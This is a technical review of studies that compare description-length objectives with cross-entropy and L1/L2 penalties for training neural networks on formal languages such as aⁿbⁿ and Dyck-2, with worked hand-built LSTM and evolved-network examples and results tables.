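A network could reach the standard networks' accuracies of 99.8% without counting. If, from the first b onward, it always predicts that the current symbol will repeat, it misses only the end marker on aⁿbⁿ, one step out of n. Since n averages about 520 in the test set, it scores 99.8%. The same rule scores 99.8% on aⁿbⁿcⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ and 99.9% on aⁿb²ⁿ. The best standard networks got exactly these scores, so their accuracy is no evidence that they counted. Their cross-entropies, about two to five times the optimum on these four languages, also suggest that they did not count.

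In one case, a flawed network got a better description-length score on the training data than a perfect network from another run. Choosing a run by its test results goes against the method, which should need only the training score. When Lan and colleagues chose by training score instead, their accuracy on aⁿbⁿcⁿ with 500 strings fell from 100% to 97.6%. They concede that the objective is not immune to overfitting and suggest an unlucky sample as a possible cause.

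### One network that is right for every n

Lan and colleagues prove that the evolved networks are correct on strings of any length for every task in the table except aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ. The proofs are possible because the networks are small.

The network for aⁿbⁿ has a single hidden unit, which feeds its value back to itself and works as a counter. Each a raises it by 1 and each b lowers it by 1. Three output units, for a, b and the end marker, produce numbers that become probabilities in two steps: negative values are set to zero, and the rest are divided by their sum. The proof traces these outputs through the four situations that can arise in a string:

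- At the start, a has the only sizeable output, so its probability is practically 1.
- After any a, the outputs for a and b are in the ratio 7 to 3, which gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3.
- After a b that leaves some a's unmatched, b has the only sizeable output.
- After the last b, the outputs for a and b are both zero, and only the end marker has a positive output.

The output for the end marker is always σ(−15), or about 3 in ten million. This barely affects the probabilities while another output is positive, but when all the others are zero, dividing by the sum gives the end marker a probability of 1. The outputs depend on which of the four situations holds and not on n, so checking four cases covers every length. The probabilities are off by less than one in a million.

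### The failure on Dyck-2

Dyck-2 needs a stack, and the search did not find one. With 20,000 training strings, the best evolved network reached 99.3% accuracy, compared with 89.0% for the best standard network, a GRU. To test whether the objective or the search was at fault, Lan and colleagues hand-built a network with a working stack and scored it on the same data. It scored 147,804 bits, 693 fewer than the best evolved network's 148,497, so the objective favoured the correct network and the search had failed to find it.

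The hand-built network may not be the global minimum, but it scores lower than the network the search found. The search therefore stopped before reaching the minimum, and its failure is not evidence against the objective.

### A benchmark that rewards learning from little data

Studies of formal languages had used different sample sizes, test lengths and criteria for success. Lan, Chemla and Katzir (2023), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Generalization for Grammar Induction*, proposed a common index. A model's index is the largest b for which it can train on 1,000/b strings and then pass an accuracy test on 1,000·b new ones, taken in order of length starting just beyond the longest training string. They tried training sets of 1,000, 500, 250 and 100 strings, so the possible scores were 1, 2, 4 and 10, or below 1 for a model that failed every test.

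The comparison covers evolved networks, LSTMs, and two networks with external memory. The Stack-LSTM is an LSTM with a stack attached, and the Baby-NTM has a memory that it can rearrange more freely. All but the evolved networks were trained on cross-entropy by gradient descent, the LSTMs also with L1 or L2 penalties. In each table cell, the first score allows an error margin of 0.5% and the second allows none.

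| Language | LSTM | Stack-LSTM | Baby-NTM | Evolved network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 10 / <1 | 10 / <1 | 10 / 1 | 10 / 10 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | <1 / <1 | 2 / <1 | 10 / <1 | <1 / <1 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ | <1 / <1 | 1 / <1 | 4 / <1 | <1 / <1 |
| aⁿbᵐcⁿ⁺ᵐ | <1 / <1 | 10 / <1 | 4 / <1 | 4 / 4 |
| Dyck-1 | <1 / <1 | <1 / <1 | <1 / <1 | 2 / 2 |
| Dyck-2 | <1 / <1 | <1 / <1 | <1 / <1 | <1 / <1 |

The margin makes a large difference on the counting languages. Lan and colleagues point out that it lets a network that predicts only b's pass the aⁿbⁿ test. Without the margin, a network has to place every end marker correctly, and only the evolved networks keep their scores. The evolved aⁿbⁿ network, trained on 100 strings with n up to 20, made no mistakes up to n = 35,000, where the test stopped. With the margin, however, the Baby-NTM did better on aⁿbⁿcⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿdⁿ than the evolved networks, which tended either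 to find the rule or to fail outright.

### Objective, architecture and search

The evolved networks differ from the LSTMs in more than their objective. They can grow or shrink to fit the task, and one unit with a connection to itself is enough to make a counter. The search tries billions of networks, whereas each LSTM is trained by gradient descent for 1,000 passes over the data. The evolved networks' better scores could come from any of these differences or several together.

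The output layer also affects the results. With no margin, the Dyck tests require a probability of exactly zero for every illegal symbol. The memory-augmented networks end in a softmax, which cannot give exactly zero, so they were bound to fail unless numerical rounding produced a zero. The evolved networks can pass because they set negative outputs to zero. But the memory-augmented networks also failed Dyck-1 with the margin, so the softmax can't fully explain their failure.

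Results for aⁿbⁿcⁿ varied under the same objective. In 2022, the search found a provably correct network from 500 strings, but in the benchmark it failed at every sample size, including 1,000 strings. For the benchmark, Lan and colleagues restricted the activation functions to linear, ReLU and tanh, which removed the unit step, and ran the search only once per setting. Either change might explain the failure.

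Lan and colleagues write that the cross-entropy objective, the gradient search or both could have caused the memory-augmented networks' errors. They had no results to separate these explanations, but they take El-Naggar's displaced optimum as a hint that the objective is at least partly responsible. A fairer test holds the search fixed and changes only the objective. The 2022 study includes one such control, in which the description-length score did better than L1 and L2. Abudy and colleagues later extended the approach to six languages, starting from golden networks.

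### How the choice of code affects the ranking

The same weights would have different lengths under another code. If weights were written as decimals, 1117/50,000, or 0.02234, would need four significant digits, which take about 13 bits plus a few for the position of the decimal point, instead of 57. But 7/3, the ratio behind the 0.7 and 0.3 of the evolved aⁿbⁿ network, would have no finite code. The lengths also depend on the integer code, which gives the number of digits as a row of ones and so uses more bits than necessary for large numbers. Writing that count with the same integer code would shorten 1117/50,000 from 57 bits to 48 and lengthen 1/10 from 13 to 16.

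The weight encoding used by Lan and colleagues suits their tasks because the stopping probabilities of their languages, such as 3/10, and the weights that counters need, such as 1 and −1, are short when written as fractions. To give a and b probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, a network needs outputs in the ratio 7/3, which takes 13 bits. If the true stopping probability had been 0.2934, the exact ratio would be 3533/1467, which takes 49 bits. The objective would then favour a simpler fraction nearby until the sample was large enough to justify the longer one. A network with the simpler fraction would still count correctly, but it would not be golden in the strict sense.

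The code also explains how the search by Abudy and colleagues on aⁿbⁿ could apparently move from a stopping probability of 3/10 to 2/7 without lengthening |H|, since the ratios these require, 7/3 and 5/2, both take 13 bits. Fitting the observed stopping frequency exactly would require the ratio 1289/500, which takes 43 bits. This would save 2.6 bits on the data but take 30 more bits than the true ratio.

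The number of bits assigned to each activation function is also a choice. Lan and colleagues set these values to reflect an intuitive notion of simplicity. A different assignment could reverse the ranking of two networks with close scores, and on a few hundred strings, a difference of ten or twenty bits can decide that ranking.

Encoding each weight separately also makes large networks count as complex almost by definition, though other codes need not. *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018) reports experiments in which deep networks with many parameters compressed their training data, even when the compressed size included the bits needed to encode the parameters.

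## A hand-built LSTM for equal numbers of a's and b's

The evolved networks differ from standard ones in objective, architecture and search. Lan and colleagues (2024) left out the evolutionary search and held the architecture fixed. They built a small LSTM by hand that gets aⁿbⁿ right, trained thousands of LSTMs of the same size by gradient descent, and compared its scores with theirs under several objectives. The study extends El-Naggar's result on the ReLU cell, but nobody has a short list of exact conditions under which an LSTM counts, so the study compares particular networks rather than proving a result about all LSTMs.

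### How the golden LSTM counts

An LSTM carries two vectors from step to step, a memory c and a hidden state h. At each symbol it computes three gates, i, f and o, which are sigmoids of weighted sums, and a candidate g, which is a tanh of a weighted sum. It then updates the two vectors, multiplying position by position:

c_t = f·c_{t−1} + i·g

h_t = o·tanh(c_t)

The forget gate f sets how much of the old memory to keep, the input gate i sets how much of the candidate g to add, and the output gate o sets how much of the memory to pass to the hidden state. *On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* gives a method for counting, which holds f and i at 1 and sets g to +1 or −1. Lan and colleagues used this method to build a complete network whose vectors have three positions. The input has one position each for #, a and b, where # marks both the start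 and the end of a string.

The memory is meant to hold [1, 1, number of a's minus number of b's]. Weights of 127 and −127 make g equal to [1, 1, 0] at the start marker, [0, 0, 1] at each a and [0, 0, −1] at each b, because tanh(127) is almost exactly 1. Biases of 127 saturate i and f near 1, so the memory adds up the values of g. The first two positions keep the 1 they received at the start, and the third is the counter.

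Each position of the output gate has a bias of −127 and a weight of 254 from one input symbol, so its sum is 127 when that symbol is present and −127 otherwise. The gate is therefore 1 in the current symbol's position and 0 in the other two. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the hidden state is [0.76, 0, 0] after the start marker and [0, 0.76, 0] after an a. After a b it is [0, 0, tanh(count)], which is all zeros when the count reaches 0.

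Finally, a linear layer turns the hidden state into three scores, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The network must distinguish four situations (the start, the a's, the b's before the last one, and the last b), but the hidden state has only three positions. Lan and colleagues solved this by setting the hidden state to zero for the last situation, so that the scores equal the linear layer's biases, and storing the logarithms of that situation's probabilities there. For each of the other situations, the weights hold the differences between its log probabilities and the biases, divided by tanh(1). After an a, for example, the scores for #, a and b are −9.70, −0.36 and −1.20, which the softmax converts to 0.00006, 0.70 and 0.30. The first probability should be 0, but 0 has no logarithm, so the construction adds 1/16,383 to every target probability.

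On the string aabb the network goes through these steps:

| Symbol read | Memory | Hidden state | Probability of #, a, b next |
|---|---|---|---|
| # | [1, 1, 0] | [0.76, 0, 0] | 0.3, 0.7, 0 |
| a | [1, 1, 1] | [0, 0.76, 0] | 0, 0.7, 0.3 |
| a | [1, 1, 2] | [0, 0.76, 0] | 0, 0.7, 0.3 |
| b | [1, 1, 1] | [0, 0, 0.76] | 0, 0, 1 |
| b | [1, 1, 0] | [0, 0, 0] | 1, 0, 0 |

The string gets a probability of 0.7 · 0.7 · 0.3 = 0.147, which is its true probability in a version of the language that includes the empty string. If two or more a's are still unmatched after a b, the third position of the hidden state is larger than 0.76, which only raises the probability of b. The network made no mistakes on any n from 1 to 1,500, and Lan and colleagues write that it is provably correct for any n. In 32-bit arithmetic, the counter is exact up to about 16.8 million, at which point adding 1 no longer changes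 it.

### The best of 3,360 trained networks

The trained LSTMs had the same three-position vectors and the same output layer. Lan and colleagues varied six settings:

- 500, 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 strings
- five random seeds
- no regularizer, or L1 or L2 with λ at 0.1, 0.5 or 1
- four rates of dropout, which switches off random units during training
- no early stopping, or stopping after 2 or 10 epochs without improvement on the validation strings
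- two ways of drawing the initial weights

That makes 4 · 5 · 7 · 4 · 3 · 2 = 3,360 configurations, each trained for up to 20,000 epochs. The network with the lowest validation loss came from a run on 1,000 strings with no regularizer, no dropout and the shorter early-stopping patience. Training used 950 of the 1,000 strings, with n up to 21, and validation used the next 50 values of n, from 22 to 71.

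This network is correct up to n = 72. At n = 73 it gives too much probability to the end marker one step early, so it begins to accept strings with one b too few. Its predictions at the start of a string are also slightly off, probably because it has fitted the frequencies of short strings in the sample. One position of its memory works as a rough counter. It doesn't quite reach 73 after 73 a's, and it ends a little below zero. It is unclear what the other two positions contribute.

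The failure at 73 probably has little to do with the validation set ending at 71. Lan and colleagues weighted the validation strings by their probability in the language, which gave n = 71 a weight of about 8 in a billion, so selection on that loss could hardly have favoured a network for being right at 71.

On the test strings, with n from 1 to 1,500, the network got 77.3% of the predictable steps right. A network that always predicted b would score 99.87%, because only 1,500 of the 1,125,750 predictable steps are end markers. Where a network first fails is therefore more informative here than its accuracy.

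### How a leaking gate limits the length

*On the Practical Computational Power of Finite Precision RNNs for Language Recognition* reports the same kind of failure in larger LSTMs with ten-position vectors. An LSTM trained on aⁿbⁿ with n up to 100 was correct up to n = 256, then began to accept strings with one b too many. The paper attributes this to gates that are not fully saturated, so the counter might rise by 0.99 and fall by only 0.98.

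Longer strings require a larger forget-gate bias, because the counter leaks whenever the gate is below 1. With a bias of w, the gate falls short of 1 by about e^(−w), and the counter loses that share of its value at each step. Over a whole string the losses add up to about e^(−w)·n². With the golden network's output layer, the prediction before the last b goes wrong once the loss reaches about 0.6 of a count. The bias therefore has to be about 6.6 to count correctly to n = 21, about 9.1 to reach 72, and about 15.1 to reach 1,500. At a bias of about 17, 32-bit rounding makes the gate exactly 1 and the leak stops.

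So the required weight grows only with the logarithm of the length. But for training strings with n up to 21, raising the bias much beyond 7 barely lowers the loss, and any penalty on its size discourages the increase. An LSTM that counts well enough for its training strings can therefore be leaky with little effect on its training loss.

### What cross-entropy registers

The training distribution makes long strings extremely rare. A string has n of at least 73 if the first 73 decisions to continue all succeed, which has a probability of

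0.7⁷³ ≈ 4.9 · 10⁻¹², or about 5 in 10¹².

One would have to draw about 200 billion strings to expect one string of that length. Even if the trained network lost 1,000 nats on every such string, its expected cross-entropy would rise by only 0.000000005 nats per string, compared with the 2.04 nats of a perfect network. The failure doesn't affect the loss on the actual training sample, because the longest string there has n = 21.

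Drawing more strings is an inefficient way to get longer ones. Ten times as many strings raise the largest n one can expect by only about 6.5, so getting from 21 to 73 takes about a hundred million times as much data. Lan and colleagues write that the failures would not go away with more training data, and they are plainly right for any realistic amount drawn from this distribution. A sample with many long strings would help more. The LSTM trained on n up to 100 stayed accurate on much longer strings, although it too eventually drifted.

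The trained and golden networks fit the data almost equally well, so the choice between them has to depend on the regularizer.

### Scores in the neighbourhood of each network

To see whether an objective would lead a search to the golden network, Lan and colleagues looked at the scores of nearby networks. They drew two random directions, δ and η, in the space of all the weights, and rescaled them so that the part of each direction that feeds a given neuron is as long as that neuron's own weights. They then computed

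L(θ + αδ + βη)

where θ stands for the network's weights, L is the objective, and α and β each take 51 evenly spaced values from −1 to 1. This gives 2,601 networks, with the original in the centre. If one of the others has a lower score, the original is not a minimum of that objective. If none has, it is the lowest point in this one plane, which has two dimensions, while the space of weights has 108 if one counts both of the bias vectors that a standard LSTM implementation uses.

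The table gives the lowest score in the plane around each network and the best test accuracy reported for it. The lowest scores may not be those of the two networks themselves.

| Objective | λ | Near golden: score | Accuracy (%) | Near best trained: score | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | – | 0.358 | 100.00 | 0.358 | 77.33 |
| With L1 | 0.1 | 250 | 100.00 | 16.7 | 77.21 |
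| With L1 | 0.5 | 1,240 | 96.23 | 81.7 | 77.21 |
| With L1 | 1.0 | 2,480 | 0.00 | 163 | 0.13 |
| With L2 | 0.1 | 37,200 | 99.87 | 42.3 | 77.21 |
| With L2 | 0.5 | 186,000 | 99.87 | 210 | 70.38 |
| With L2 | 1.0 | 372,000 | 99.87 | 420 | 70.38 |
| Description length | – | 3,920 | 100.00 | 5,880 | 77.98 |

Without a regularizer, the two networks score the same to three decimal places. The trained network scores far better than the golden one with L1 or L2, but worse under the description-length objective. Lan and colleagues conclude that only the description-length objective has a minimum at the golden network, and that the failure to reach perfect solutions is "an inherent and pathological property" of the way people train current models.

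The 99.87% in the L2 rows is exactly what a network gets if it never predicts the end of a string, so the L2 minimum near the golden network has probably lost the ability to compare the two counts. That supports Lan and colleagues' reading. The L1 row with λ = 0.1 does not support it, because the lowest point there still gets 100%. Going by the published weights, the golden network would score 251, so this lowest point is likely a slightly different network that still passes every test.

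The paper defines cross-entropy as an average over time steps, but the data term in its description-length scores must be a sum. An average of 0.358 would be negligible next to thousands of bits for the weights. Under the paper's formula, the golden network's weights take about 1,100 bits, and 950 strings at 2.94 bits each take about 2,800. Together these match the reported total of 3,920, within the variation expected between samples.

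### The price of the weight 127

The L1 and L2 rows do use the average loss per symbol, so λ must be multiplied by the number of symbols to compare the penalty with the total loss. The training set has about 5,400 symbols, so with λ = 0.1 the L1 penalty for one unit of weight equals about 540 nats, or 780 bits, of loss on the whole set. In the description-length objective, the weight with the longest encoding in the golden network takes about 50 bits.

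With a penalty this heavy, an LSTM with all its weights at zero scores better than both networks. It gives each of the three symbols a probability of ⅓, so its cross-entropy is ln 3 = 1.10, and its penalty is zero. The trained network scores 16.7 and the golden network 250. The all-zero LSTM also beats both in every other L1 and L2 row of the table. For the trained network to beat it, λ would have to be below about 0.0045 with L1 and 0.0018 with L2, but the smallest value in the grid was 0.1. It is therefore unsurprising that the best network came from a run without a regularizer, and the table contains no evidence about weaker, more useful penalties.

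The golden network's weights are also much larger than they need to be. In 32-bit arithmetic, an input of 17 is enough to make a sigmoid exactly 1. If 17 replaces 127 and 34 replaces 254, the network still counts exactly and its code is 64 bits shorter. Only the forget gate has to be saturated, because the steps tanh(w) and tanh(−w) cancel for any w, and an input gate that is the same for a and b scales both steps equally. The next table recomputes the scores for λ = 0.1. In the third row, the forget gate keeps its biases of 17, the input gate has biases of 3, the weights into g are 2 in size, the mask uses 16 and −8, and the output layer is adjusted to match.

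| Network | Cross-entropy with L1 | Cross-entropy with L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Golden, built with 127 | 251 | 40,400 |
| Golden, built with 17 | 42 | 833 |
| Only the forget gate saturated | 24 | 307 |
| Best trained (lowest nearby point) | 16.7 | 42.3 |
| All weights zero | 1.10 | 1.10 |

Under L1, the gap between the golden and the trained network shrinks from a factor of 15 to less than 1.5. Most of the original gap therefore came from the choice of 127 rather than from any requirement of counting. Under L2, the gap is still a factor of seven.

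L1 and L2 still rank this trained network above a perfect counter after the recalculation. The two networks have almost the same cross-entropy, so the one with the smaller weights scores better for any λ above roughly 0.00001. The size of the difference does change, however, so the original table is not a reliable measure of how badly these penalties fit the task. These scores also don't identify the network that minimizes cross-entropy with a mild penalty, which could be an LSTM that counts to several hundred or one that fails at 30.

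### Would any tidy network have passed?

The evidence for the description-length objective has a different weakness. Most of the golden network's 108 weights are zeros, and sixteen others are whole numbers that Lan and colleagues chose partly for their short codes. A step in a random direction turns many of these into arbitrary decimals at once. Even the smallest step on the grid, 4% of the length of a neuron's weights, turns a 0 into something like 1.454 or a 127 into something like 124.638. Each change adds 30 bits or more, so the whole step adds at least several hundred. The data term cannot offset this, because refitting the network's probabilities saves less than one bit per parameter on average.

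The golden network was therefore bound to be the lowest point in the plane, largely regardless of whether it was correct. Any network with equally simple weights and a reasonable fit to the training strings would have passed the same test.

The comparison with the trained network has a related problem, which is that gradient descent did not take code length into account, and Lan and colleagues rounded the resulting weights only to the nearest fraction with a denominator of at most 1,000. The two networks differ by 1,960 bits, or about 18 bits per weight. Rounding 1.454, which is 727/500, to 3/2 shortens its code from 41 bits to 11. If about 65 of the weights could be rounded that much without making the predictions worse, the trained network would close the gap. This may well not be possible, but Lan and colleagues report no attempt. Rounding did repair El-Naggar's linear counters, so a fair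 test would have to check both the score and the behaviour of the rounded network.

### A wrong network with a shorter description

Lan and colleagues acknowledge that, with L1 or L2, a network with perfect performance might still lie at a better optimum elsewhere, though they think this is unlikely. They also acknowledge that a network might have a better description-length score than the golden network but perform worse. They believe a reasonable code makes this unlikely too. They think a better-scoring network is more likely to perform perfectly as well, since they built the golden network by hand and did not optimize it.

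Changing one weight in the golden LSTM, the counter's forget-gate bias, from 127 to 7 produces a network of the kind they considered unlikely. In binary, 7 has three digits and 127 has seven, so the network's code is 8 bits shorter. The gate's value is now 0.9991, so the counter leaks. At n = 21, the network predicts the last b with a probability of about 0.98, which adds 0.02 bits to the length of the encoded data. The increase is smaller on shorter strings and totals less than a tenth of a bit over the whole training set. The leaky network's total is therefore almost 8 bits lower than the golden network's, even though it predicts the end of the string one b too early from n = 26 onward.

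This network, which differs from the golden network in one weight, also has the lowest loss in its own plane of random directions, for the same reason. The loss-surface method would have identified it as a minimum just as readily. This leaves some doubt about whether the golden network is a minimum, because a random direction almost never changes only that one weight.

Using 17 for the golden network's bias reduces the leaky network's advantage to 4 bits. A leak of this size adds about 0.0005 bits per string on average, nearly all of it from rare strings with n above 20, so the data would need roughly 10,000 strings to offset 4 bits. With that much data, the objective would favour a larger bias, and the best candidate would be 15, the largest number with four binary digits. It takes only 2 bits more than 7 and counts correctly to about n = 1,400. The exact counter takes another 2 bits, and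 a string long enough to justify them has a probability of around 10⁻²¹⁷.

The description-length objective does better here than a penalty on weight size, but not in the way the study suggests. Increasing a weight from 8 to 15 does not lengthen the description, because both numbers have four binary digits, whereas the L1 and L2 penalties grow with every unit. A moderate amount of data is therefore enough to move the optimum from a counter that fails at 26 to one that works past 1,000. However, the objective does not single out the network that is correct at every length.

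Part of the reason is that an LSTM's sigmoid can approach 1 but reaches it only through rounding, so a perfect counter needs a larger parameter value than a good one. In the evolved networks, by contrast, the perfect counter needs a recurrent weight of exactly 1, which has a shorter code than any leaky value near it. Whether description length favours the general solution therefore depends on how compactly the architecture can express it.

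### Early stopping and other objections

Lan and colleagues also used two methods of limiting overfitting that are not part of the objective, dropout and early stopping, to give the trained networks their best chance. Early stopping helped. Without it or a regularizer, the best trained network had a test accuracy of 64.97% instead of 77.33%. Lan and colleagues treat early stopping as a partial remedy for an objective that the perfect network does not minimize. Training did not produce a perfect counter with or without early stopping.

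The main argument against L1 and L2 is that small weights can hold a lot of information. Lan and colleagues admit that gradient descent would most probably never find a weight that stores a whole stack in its digits, but they argue that such solutions still exist in the search space and that a better search might find them. That is a reason to distrust the penalties in principle, though the trained network has more ordinary faults, since its counter leaks and its probabilities follow the sample too closely.

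Lan and colleagues take their results as a warning about what is lost when L1 or L2 is used as a smooth substitute for the description length, which gradient descent cannot minimize. They tested only one language and one architecture, but they see no prior reason why the results should not extend to transformers or convolutional networks.

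## Six languages and three ways of searching

The random steps around the golden LSTM could not show whether changing a single weight would improve its score. A genetic algorithm routinely makes such small changes. For each of six languages, Abudy and colleagues put a golden network into the starting population of a genetic search, ran the search under several objectives, and examined the final network. They then repeated the test with gradient descent on three of the languages.

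### Starting from a known solution

Abudy presents the method as a way to compare objectives without scoring every possible hypothesis. Under a good objective, a search that starts at the known solution should stay there or move to one that is at least as good. Starting there also rules out the possibility that the search never reached the solution, which happened with the evolved networks on Dyck-2.

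If a run starts with the golden network and ends with one that has a lower score, the golden network does not minimize that objective on that training set, however poor the search was. A run that ends with the golden network does not prove that it is the minimum, because the mutations may have missed a network with a lower score.

There were three experiments:

- In the architecture search, each population held one golden network and 499 random ones, and mutations could change units, connections, activation functions and weights.
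- In the weight search, every network started as a copy of the golden one, and mutations could change only weights and biases.
- In the third experiment, gradient descent trained the golden network for 1,000 epochs.

Both genetic searches ran for up to 25,000 generations or 48 hours under four objectives: description length, cross-entropy with L1, cross-entropy with L2, and cross-entropy alone. Cross-entropy alone does not limit a network's size, so Abudy and colleagues capped |H| in those runs at three times that of the golden network. The third experiment used gradient descent, which cannot minimize description length, so it omitted that objective.

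### The languages and their golden networks

Four of the languages are aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ, Dyck-1 and Dyck-2. The fifth consists of nested additions such as ((1+1)+(1+1)), in which each term is a 1 with probability 0.67 and another bracketed sum with probability 0.33. Processing it requires a stack to track which term of each sum comes next. The sixth is a toy English with one noun, three verbs and relative clauses. For example, "dogs chase dogs dogs chase" means that dogs chase the dogs that dogs chase. Each training set has 500 strings.

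The golden network for Dyck-2 is the hand-built one from the 2022 study by Lan and colleagues. It stores the stack as a single integer in base 3, with the digit 2 for a round bracket and 1 for a square one. To add a bracket, it multiplies the integer by 3 and adds the bracket's digit, so ([ becomes 2·3 + 1 = 7. Dividing 7 by 3 leaves a remainder of 1, so the top bracket is square. Dividing by 3 and rounding down removes that bracket and leaves 2, the round one. The network needs 23 units for this, some of which multiply their inputs instead of adding them, and its code takes 579 bits.

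The golden networks for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1 came from long earlier searches that minimized description length, so it would be surprising if a new search with the same objective discarded them. People built the other three by hand without trying to make them short, so those three languages are the harder test of the description-length objective.

### Test sets that contain every short string

A random test sample would miss most of the rare strings. Abudy and colleagues instead took every string of the language up to a limit and weighted each string s by its true probability P(s):

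test loss = −Σ P(s)·log₂ q(s)

q(s) is the probability that the network gives to the whole string. They report the percentage by which this loss exceeds the loss of the true distribution. For aⁿbⁿ and aⁿbⁿcⁿ, the limit is the largest n in the training set plus 1,000. It is 10 symbols for the two Dyck languages, 40 for nested addition and 20 for toy English. Where a probability of 0 would make the loss infinite, they replace it with 10⁻¹⁰, which corresponds to 33.2 bits, and mark the result.

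The test strings for the Dyck languages are short. Dyck-1 has 65 strings of up to ten brackets, including the empty one, and their probabilities add up to 95.5%. They contribute 1.77 bits to the true distribution's loss, which matches the reported optimum, but the loss over the whole language is 2.75 bits. The strings outside the test set therefore account for more than a third of the loss, though their total probability is only 4.5%. Training strings can have up to 200 brackets, so the Dyck tests do not measure length generalization. A string of ten brackets can nest at most five deep, so a network that can track only five open brackets could get a perfect score.

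### Results of the genetic searches

Each cell of the table gives the test-set gap in percent, first for the architecture search and then for the weight search. A dagger marks a network that assigned zero probability to at least one string in the language.

| Language | Description length | L1 | L2 | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2† / 0.2 | 11.4† / 0.1 | 13.0† / 0.2 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 3.2† / 0.0 | 0.6 / 0.1 |
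| Dyck-1 | 0.1 / 0.1 | 7.5† / 1.1 | 10.7† / 1.2 | 15.1† / 1.3 |
| Dyck-2 | 2.0 / 0.0 | 16.1† / 2.8† | 21.3† / 11.2† | 12.5† / 19.5† |
| Nested addition | −0.4 / 0.1 | 1.0† / 0.4† | 1.4† / 5.1† | 7.0† / 21.3† |
| Toy English | 2.0† / 0.8 | 12.6† / 12.7† | 21.0† / 39.3† | 39.4† / 38.4† |

In the architecture search, all 18 runs with L1, L2 or no penalty replaced the golden network with another, and 16 of them ended with a network that rules out some grammatical strings, which is a mistake about the rule itself and not just about how often strings occur. Among the six runs with description length, only the one on toy English made this mistake. The description-length objective also ranks the golden network above all 36 networks that the other objectives selected in the two searches.

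L1 and L2 do so badly here partly because neither penalizes a network for having more units. On Dyck-2, the L1 search found a network that encodes the training data in 112 fewer bits than the golden network does. Its code is nearly three times as long as the golden network's, but its L1 sum is only 36.0, compared with 27.3. L2 can even favour larger networks. The golden aⁿbⁿ network contains a weight of −3, which adds 9 to the sum of squares. Two connections in a row with weights of 2 and −1.5, joined by an extra linear unit, have the same effect but add only 6.25. The L2 search on aⁿbⁿ found a network whose code is more than four times as long as the golden network's, although its sum of squares is 2.9 instead of 15.

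Both penalties also left out the biases. The golden aⁿbⁿ network has a bias of −15, which would add 225 to the sum of squares, yet Abudy lists a sum of 15. Many people exclude biases when training ordinary networks, but in a search that can add units freely, excluding them lets the network store information in the biases without increasing the penalty.

In the weight search, networks cannot grow, and most of the test gap on the counting languages disappears. On aⁿbⁿ, the gap with L2 falls from 11.4% to 0.1%. The networks found with L1 and L2 encode the aⁿbⁿ training data in 1,528.92 and 1,528.96 bits. A perfect counter refitted to the stopping frequency of that sample would need 1,529.15 bits and have a test gap of 0.17%. These figures are so close that the two networks may well count correctly, with a slightly wrong stopping probability.

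On the other three languages, all nine runs without description length ended with networks that rule out grammatical strings, even with the architecture fixed. However, L1 reduced the gap from 19.5% with no penalty to 2.8% on Dyck-2, and from 21.3% to 0.4% on nested addition.

### Gradient descent from the golden weights

Step functions, rounding and remainders have no useful slope, so gradient descent cannot train the golden networks that contain them. Abudy and colleagues had golden networks without such functions for aⁿbⁿ, aⁿbⁿcⁿ and Dyck-1. They trained these networks with Adam, a version of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight, using a learning rate of 0.0001 and λ = 1. The table gives the test gaps in percent.

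| Language | Before training | No penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aⁿbⁿ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 2.1 |
| Dyck-1 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 4.4 |

Test loss rose in every run, but without a penalty it rose by only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. On aⁿbⁿ, plain gradient descent lowered the training loss from 1,532.33 to 1,529.48 bits. This is 0.3 bits above the loss of the perfect counter with a refitted stopping probability, whose test gap also rounds to 0.2%. The run is therefore good evidence that training refits the stopping probability, but very weak evidence that it damages the counter. The number of bits needed to encode the weights grew from 274 to 5,524, as it would after almost any training by gradient descent.

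The runs with a penalty drifted further and were still drifting when they ended. Adam moves a weight by about the learning rate at each step when the gradient keeps pointing the same way, so 1,000 steps can move it by about 0.1. In the L2 run on aⁿbⁿ, the sum of squares fell by 10.9, close to the 11.3 it would have fallen if every weight had shrunk by 0.1. The gaps in the table therefore depend on the number of steps and don't show where the minimum is.

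The penalty also seems to have outweighed the training loss. In the L1 run on aⁿbⁿ, the training loss rose by 11.7 bits while the L1 sum fell by 0.7. If the objective had been the total loss plus the L1 sum, training would have made it worse by about 11 bits. The same happened in three of the other five runs with a penalty. This is probably because training used the average loss, as in the LSTM study. The aⁿbⁿ training set has 4,078 predictions, so with λ = 1 and an average over predictions, one unit of weight counts as much as 4,078 nats of total loss. The objective would then be about 1.1 for a network with no weights and more than 56 for the golden network. That training moved away from the golden network under such a penalty is therefore little evidence about L1 or L2 at a sensible strength.

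### Where description length also leaves the golden network

Abudy and colleagues write that only description length met their standard in all the experiments. However, the results for the three hand-built networks are mixed. The table shows the sum of both parts of the score, in bits.

| Language | Network | Code length | Training data | Total | Test gap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-2 | Golden | 579 | 2,121.53 | 2,700.53 | 0.0 |
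| | Weight search | 490 | 2,121.53 | 2,611.53 | 0.0 |
| | Architecture search | 327 | 2,130.28 | 2,457.28 | 2.0 |
| Nested addition | Golden | 967 | 2,581.29 | 3,548.29 | 0.1 |
| | Weight search | 635 | 2,581.29 | 3,216.29 | 0.1 |
| | Architecture search | 431 | 2,581.07 | 3,012.07 | −0.4 |
| Toy English | Golden | 870 | 2,232.74 | 3,102.74 | 0.0 |
| | Weight search | 552 | 2,237.59 | 2,789.59 | 0.8 |
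| | Architecture search | 414 | 2,231.96 | 2,645.96 | 2.0† |

None of the three golden networks was the minimum. On nested addition this may be harmless, since the search replaced a clumsy golden network with one that is less than half as long and fits the training data equally well. The new network's test loss is 0.4% below the optimum, which is possible only because the test set leaves out long strings. A network can lower its loss on such a test by giving long strings too little probability. For example, a network that gets every bracket right but gives a nested sum a probability of 0.313 instead of 0.33 would also have a test loss 0.4% below the optimum.

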